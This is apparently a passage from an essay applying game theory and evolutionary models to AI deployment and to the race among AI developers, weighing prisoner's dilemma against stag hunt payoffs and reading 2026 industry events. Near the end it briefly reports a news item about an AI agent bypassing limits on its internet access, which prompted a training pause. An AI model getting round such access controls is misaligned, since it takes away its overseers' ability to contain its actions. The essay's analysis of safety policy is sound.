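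As in the experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, selection in these studies acts on instructions, or on combinations of a model and an instruction. Vallinder and Hughes argue that deployed agents also evolve, because they vary, pass on behaviour, and gain users by doing their tasks well. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as the units of selection. A model reproduces when developers fine-tune it, train other models on its outputs, or build successors to it. Its fitness is its performance on many tasks, so a model that gets poor deals in negotiations could still have many successors if it writes good code.

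The appropriate selection process also depends on how deployed agents spread. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that the Moran process has no step in which a player decides whether to change strategy. Users do make that decision, so the imitation rule in the 2026 group games is closer to how they would switch agents. But Willis and colleagues acknowledge that this model leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching.

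Huynh and colleagues came closer to selection among deployed systems by letting different models play together and treating each model as a strategy. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least. When it was 30, split into random groups of six, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share if the risk was moderate or high. Pacheco and colleagues found the same effect of population size in their group game, where cooperators could do better than defectors only if the population was larger than one group. Willis and colleagues found that large groups made cooperation harder, but a larger population made it easier in the study by Huynh and colleagues because the groups stayed the same size.

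Models may also be replaced before selection has much effect. When aggressive agents started as the majority, they took over in 66 percent of runs with ChatGPT-4o but 22 percent with GPT-5.4 Mini. Willis and colleagues ran their group games for 2,000 generations with the same three models, and say that their results concern where selection leads, not how long it takes. Two thousand generations would take 38 years if users reconsidered their choice of agent every week, and five and a half years if they did so every day.

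## Applying the models to AI developers

AI developers also choose between strategies. A cautious developer holds a system back until it has adequate safeguards, while a racing developer continues without them. Writers on AI policy often call this choice a prisoner's dilemma, but whether it is one depends on the payoffs. Analysts can't set these as an experimenter would, so they have to estimate them from beliefs about how dangerous the technology is, how much the winner would gain and how soon rivals would notice that someone was racing.

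### From beliefs to payoffs

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* works out the payoffs for two sides, such as the United States and China, that could each build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If neither builds it, both get 0. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gains G and the other side loses G. With probability q the winner loses control, and then both sides lose D. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The payoffs are therefore:

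- R = 0
- T = (1−q)G − qD
- S = −(1−q)G − qD
- P = −qD

Racing against a cautious rival is worthwhile if T is above 0, which means q is below G/(G+D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (G = 1 and D = 9), the threshold for q is 10 percent.

| Risk of disaster (q) | T | P | S | Game | Invasion barrier of caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
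| 15% | −0.50 | −1.35 | −2.20 | Stag hunt | 37% |
| 20% | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 30% | −2.00 | −2.70 | −3.40 | Stag hunt | 74% |

Raising the risk from 5 to 15 percent thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Racers are exploitative in every row, since they get more from a cautious rival than from another racer. The essay responds to a claim that agreements need a risk "well north of 50%" to work. By the essay's formula, the risk has to exceed 50 percent only if the harm from disaster is no greater than the benefit of winning.

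Even in the stag hunt with a 15 percent risk, a side should hold back only if it is at least 63 percent sure that the other will too. At any risk below 100 percent, a side that expects its rival to race does better by racing as well.

The game changes if the developers hold different beliefs. If they believe losing is only half as bad as winning is good, both prefer mutual racing to mutual caution when the risk is below 2.7 percent. Mutual caution is then not Pareto-superior to mutual racing, so the two sides have no better outcome to protect.

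At the other extreme, caution can be the better choice whatever the rival does. The essay's author notes in the comments that this can happen if the loser's system may also cause a disaster. Suppose that each of two racing systems independently causes a disaster with probability q. When q is 15 percent, P falls from −1.35 to −2.50, which is worse than the −2.20 from holding back alone. With these numbers, caution is always better once q exceeds 1/9 (about 11 percent), so the game is a stag hunt only when q is between 10 and about 11 percent.

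Verification can also make mutual caution stable. Suppose a cautious side discovers a racing rival with probability v, early enough to join the race on equal terms. The racer then gets P instead of T. At a risk of 5 percent, racing in secret yields less than caution once v exceeds 53 percent. The condition is the same as for tit for tat, with v in place of δ. If v is 80 percent, mutual caution has a barrier of 58 percent, even though the same game without verification is a prisoner's dilemma.

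### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Both countries accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. If the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

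In this model one of the countries is certain to develop AGI, so a cautious country builds it more carefully instead of declining to build it. An agreement to take precautions and an agreement to stop have different payoffs, so one could be a stag hunt and the other a prisoner's dilemma.

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the disaster doesn't deter developers who are already racing. Both the leader and the follower would suffer it, so it cancels out when a developer compares going first with letting the rival go first. The same is true of the payoffs above, where P − S is (1−q)G and doesn't contain D. But D appears in R − T, which is what a developer loses by being the only one to race. The two results are compatible because Tan takes the rival's racing as given, while Abraham and colleagues look at the choice before the race begins.

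The cancellation also requires that a second racer add nothing to the risk. If it adds enough, caution is the better strategy even against a racing rival, as in the example with independent risks. Evidence on how much a second racer adds to the risk would therefore help more than further argument about how bad the disaster would be.

Tan's two proposed remedies are to share the winnings and to make developers liable for unsafe deployment. Liability can only work as a deterrent here, since nobody could collect damages after an extinction. In the example with a risk of 5 percent, sharing would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt if it cut both the winner's gain and the loser's loss from 1 to less than 0.47. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits widely, among the reasons AI development need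 not become an arms race.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for a nation to race as a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2. It rejects that case because racing makes war, misuse and loss of control more likely, even for the winner, and because the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. Both objections reduce T, and if T falls below R, the game is a stag hunt. The paper asks readers to take only the order of the payoffs seriously, which is enough to identify the game but not to calculate a barrier.

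### How much safety a race leaves

Developers can also choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

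A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. Against this, the cut makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

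safety = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. The figures below follow from the formulas in the paper with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster, capabilities unknown | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
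| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always increases the risk, which is also higher when developers know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. This complicates the case for verification. Inspectors may help by revealing whether a rival is taking precautions, but if they reveal how close it is to winning, the leader may take fewer precautions.

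More teams usually increase the risk too, though not always. When each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5, and μ is 6, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Recent models also differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models an activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown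 threshold. In that model, the main danger comes from having a second competitor, and further competitors reduce recklessness. A merger of two developers could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on which model is closer to the truth.

### An evolutionary model of the race

None of these models has a population in which strategies spread. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) added one in *To regulate or not*. In their model, developers meet in pairs and race for supremacy in some area of AI. Reaching it takes W rounds at normal speed. The winner gets a prize B, and developers who finish together share it. In each round, the two also divide a smaller benefit b in proportion to their speeds.

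A safe developer pays a cost c in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1, but with probability p a disaster wipes out its earnings. Someone may also discover its unsafe work in any round, in which case it gets nothing for that round. There are three strategies:

- Always safe.
- Always unsafe.
- Conditionally safe, which is tit for tat with safe development as cooperation.

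Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy others who earn more. They calculate how much of the time a population of 100 developers uses each strategy when mutations are rare.

In an early race, the prize is near and much larger than the benefits along the way. In the paper's main example, B is 10,000 and W is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round, while b is only 4. An unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds, so it earns the prize s times as fast as a safe one. Setting R to 1 and ignoring the small terms gives S = 0, T = 2s(1−p) and P = s(1−p). The table uses the paper's speed, s = 1.5.

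| Risk of disaster (p) | T | P | Game | Developers earn more if all are | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.2 | Racing pays everyone more | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Safe | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.45 | Stag hunt, barrier 18% | Safe | Unsafe |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.3 | Stag hunt, barrier 57% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues divide early races into three zones. In the "innovation zone", where p is below 1 − 1/s (33 percent here), unsafe development has the highest payoff and spreads. In the "compliance zone", where p is above 1 − 1/(3s) (78 percent), safe development has the highest payoff and spreads. In the "dilemma zone" between them, developers would get higher payoffs if all were safe, but selection favours unsafe development.

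The dilemma zone contains two games. Up to a risk of 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 percent, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and safety would collapse as soon as a regulator stopped enforcing it. Between 67 and 78 percent it is a stag hunt, so a temporary rule that made everyone safe could have a lasting effect. That effect would last only as long as few developers turned unsafe at once, because the barrier is below one-half.

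Conditional safety doesn't help in an early race, because an unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round and, in the model, wins the whole prize even if the other developer then drops its precautions too. Increasing the number of teams in each race from two to five moves the start of the compliance zone from 78 to 94 percent, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

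In a late race, the prize is so distant that only the benefits in each round matter. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of discovery, developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if p exceeds 50 percent. Selection, however, favours conditionally safe developers over unsafe ones once p exceeds 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, selection therefore favours safety even though developers would earn more if all were unsafe, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this range.

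This conclusion depends partly on a questionable payoff. A conditionally safe developer who meets an unsafe one cuts corners in every round after the first, yet in the payoff table only the unsafe developer risks disaster. If both faced the same risk, the 25 percent threshold would rise to 50 percent, and the disagreement between selection and developers' earnings would disappear in this example. A disagreement remains when discovery is likely. With a 50 percent chance of discovery in each round, selection favours safety, even if unconditional, at any value of p, but developers would earn more if they were all unsafe when p is below 33 percent.

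"Social welfare" in this model means the developers' average payoff. In one extension, a disaster also destroys some of the safe rival's earnings, but the early thresholds stay the same because that rival has already lost the prize and has little left to lose. Neither version counts harm to customers or the public. The innovation zone is therefore where unsafe development benefits developers on average, though it may harm everyone else.

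### Sanctions, rewards and commitments

In an early race with a risk of 60 percent, T is 1.2 and P is 0.6. A reward of more than 0.2 (a tenth of the prize) for each safe developer turns this prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a reward of more than 0.4 (a fifth of the prize) makes selection favour safety. A fine that lowers unsafe developers' average payoff by the same amount has the same effect on the difference between safe and unsafe payoffs.

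It is hard to know when to fine developers. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, point out that a fine in the innovation zone lowers developers' payoffs. To avoid this, a regulator would have to know the risk and the speed advantage early, when there is little evidence about either.

One proposal lets developers choose, before a race, whether to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both developers agree, and one that breaks it faces a sanction from its rival or from an outside institution. A developer that never commits can skip safety precautions without penalty, but it gains no advantage over developers willing to commit, because they will then skip precautions too.

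The population includes false committers, who promise safety and race anyway, and second-order free riders, who leave punishment to others. In the version where sanctions slow the cheat much more than the punisher, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher ends up faster. Commitments produced more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone, without punishing beneficial risk-taking.

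This scheme requires developers to see who has committed and who has cheated, and to find out before the cheater has won. It doesn't require anyone to know the risk.

### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played such a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Races lasted at least five rounds and averaged nine.

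People often chose the unsafe option, even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. The researchers had expected fewer unsafe choices at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference. People's attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's last move, and people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had chosen it.

The evidence for the result in the title is weaker. Being ahead made unsafe choices less likely when both players had just been safe, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). All the findings about rivals and race position come from unplanned, exploratory analyses.

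They also fitted an evolutionary model with a fourth strategy, suspicious tit for tat, which starts unsafe. Under fairly strong selection, constant unsafe play does best at the lowest risk, suspicious tit for tat at 60 percent risk, and conditional safety at 90 percent. But the model fits the data best with very weak selection and frequent mutation, when a strategy's success has little effect on how common it becomes. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that selection explains what people did. People's tendency to copy a rival's last move is better evidence, because it bears on whether developers would reciprocate.

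*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models on the same race and on a version with more than two companies, and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did. Companies that ask such models for strategic advice may therefore get answers that differ from what a human rival would do.

### Reading the events of 2026

Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* describes the AI industry as an arms race in which no one wants to ease up first. That reluctance fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because in both games S, the payoff for easing up alone, is below P, the payoff when no one eases up. It doesn't fit a game in which caution is the better choice whatever rivals do.

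Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is an example. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A player in either game would drop an unconditional promise if it expected others to race. Requiring a large lead also matches the public-information case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows.

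In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies accept outside evaluators on their premises, coordinate the pace of development and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

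We would expect a matching pledge in a stag hunt. It also fits a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in a single-round one it could be a promise that the sender doesn't mean to keep. Outside evaluators may be little burden to a company or even reassure its customers, in which case accepting them benefits the company whether or not its rivals do the same. Altman's pledge is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would match a slowdown, which would be a much greater sacrifice.

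Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) also reports him saying that Meta had held back one of its own models. These positions can be consistent, because a company can be in different games for different risks. He may think the shared risk is low enough that everyone gains more by racing, or he may hope to gain while others slow down, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would. The delay fits a third game, in which a faulty product would hurt Meta itself, so caution is its best choice whatever its rivals do.

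OpenAI's pause later that month fits this third game best. The company stopped training its most capable models after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI didn't make the pause conditional on its rivals pausing too. But a delay of a few weeks may do little harm to a leading developer, so the pause is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

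On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Its terms, covered in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), are voluntary and carry no legal penalty. Signing is consistent with every game discussed here. In a stag hunt, the accord could help by making each company more confident in the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, it should fail, as promises did in Charness's experiment, unless the auditors catch cheats early and the other signatories respond. The accord has no sanctions of its own, unlike the commitments that worked in the evolutionary model.

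Some possible entrants are outside such agreements. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models. If their developers can progress without help, a joint pause of more than four months would let them catch up. If they depend on copying the leaders' methods and outputs, a pause would slow them as well, and the signatories could pause for longer before losing their lead. We can't tell which is true from the four-month estimate alone.

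### A few large firms are not a population

All the evolutionary models assume many similar players who meet at random and copy success. The main objection to applying them to AI developers is that there are only a few leading developers, which differ in size, know each other and plan ahead. Even so, selection could act on their policies, because investors move money to companies that seem to be winning, customers leave slower products, and managers imitate rivals. A cautious company could then shrink even if nobody decided that caution was a mistake.

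This reply has some force, but selection and foresight can lead to opposite outcomes. In the stag hunt at the start of this section, with two companies and a 15 percent risk, a company that plans ahead stays cautious because mutual caution yields 0 and racing alone yields −0.5. But investors who back the more successful company choose the racer, because it gets −0.5 while the cautious company gets −2.2. If companies meet in random pairs, a lone racer earns more on average than the cautious companies only if there are five or fewer companies in total.

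Selection also can't respond to a disaster that hasn't happened. The payoffs above include the expected loss from disaster, but while the world survives, investors and imitators see only who won. A successful racer has then gained 1 and its cautious rival has lost 1, whatever the risk was. Selection on results therefore favours racing even where the full payoffs make the game a stag hunt. Smaller failures that harm the company responsible, such as a security breach, can lead the market to favour caution. Caution about a shared catastrophe has to come from people who look ahead, including investors, insurers and regulators.

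Companies may also disagree about the risk. If one company puts it at 15 percent and another at 5 percent, the second gains by racing whatever the first does. The first can foresee this, so it races too. Mutual caution is therefore not an equilibrium, even though the first company would have stayed cautious if the second had. Polborn finds something similar in his model, where the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be equilibria.

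Modellers can allow for different roles by giving each its own population. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) gives developers, users, regulators and media as an example. It proves that if there are two populations with two strategies each, and payoffs depend only on the other population, the two populations never settle back into a mixture of strategies after a disturbance. Suppose that developers cut corners when few regulators inspect, and regulators stop inspecting when most developers are safe. Safety and inspection would then keep rising and falling in turn, so a year of good behaviour would be a poor reason to cut the inspection budget.

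Ordinary repeated-game analysis usually suits the leading companies better than evolutionary analysis does. It allows for differences in the companies' payoffs and beliefs, and researchers can use it to work out whether a company gains by breaking an agreement once the others can respond. It works well for dealings that recur and that rivals can observe, such as sharing test results, reporting incidents or releasing models in stages. Evolutionary analysis is more useful for the many smaller developers and users who copy whatever seems to work, including those who build on open-weight models.

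Repetition stops sustaining cooperation if one company could soon win for good, because the others would have no later round in which to respond. Conditionally safe developers fail in an early race for a similar reason. When a permanent win is that close, the decision is close to a single-round game and depends on what each company believes about the risk and whether it can tell that its rivals are holding back.
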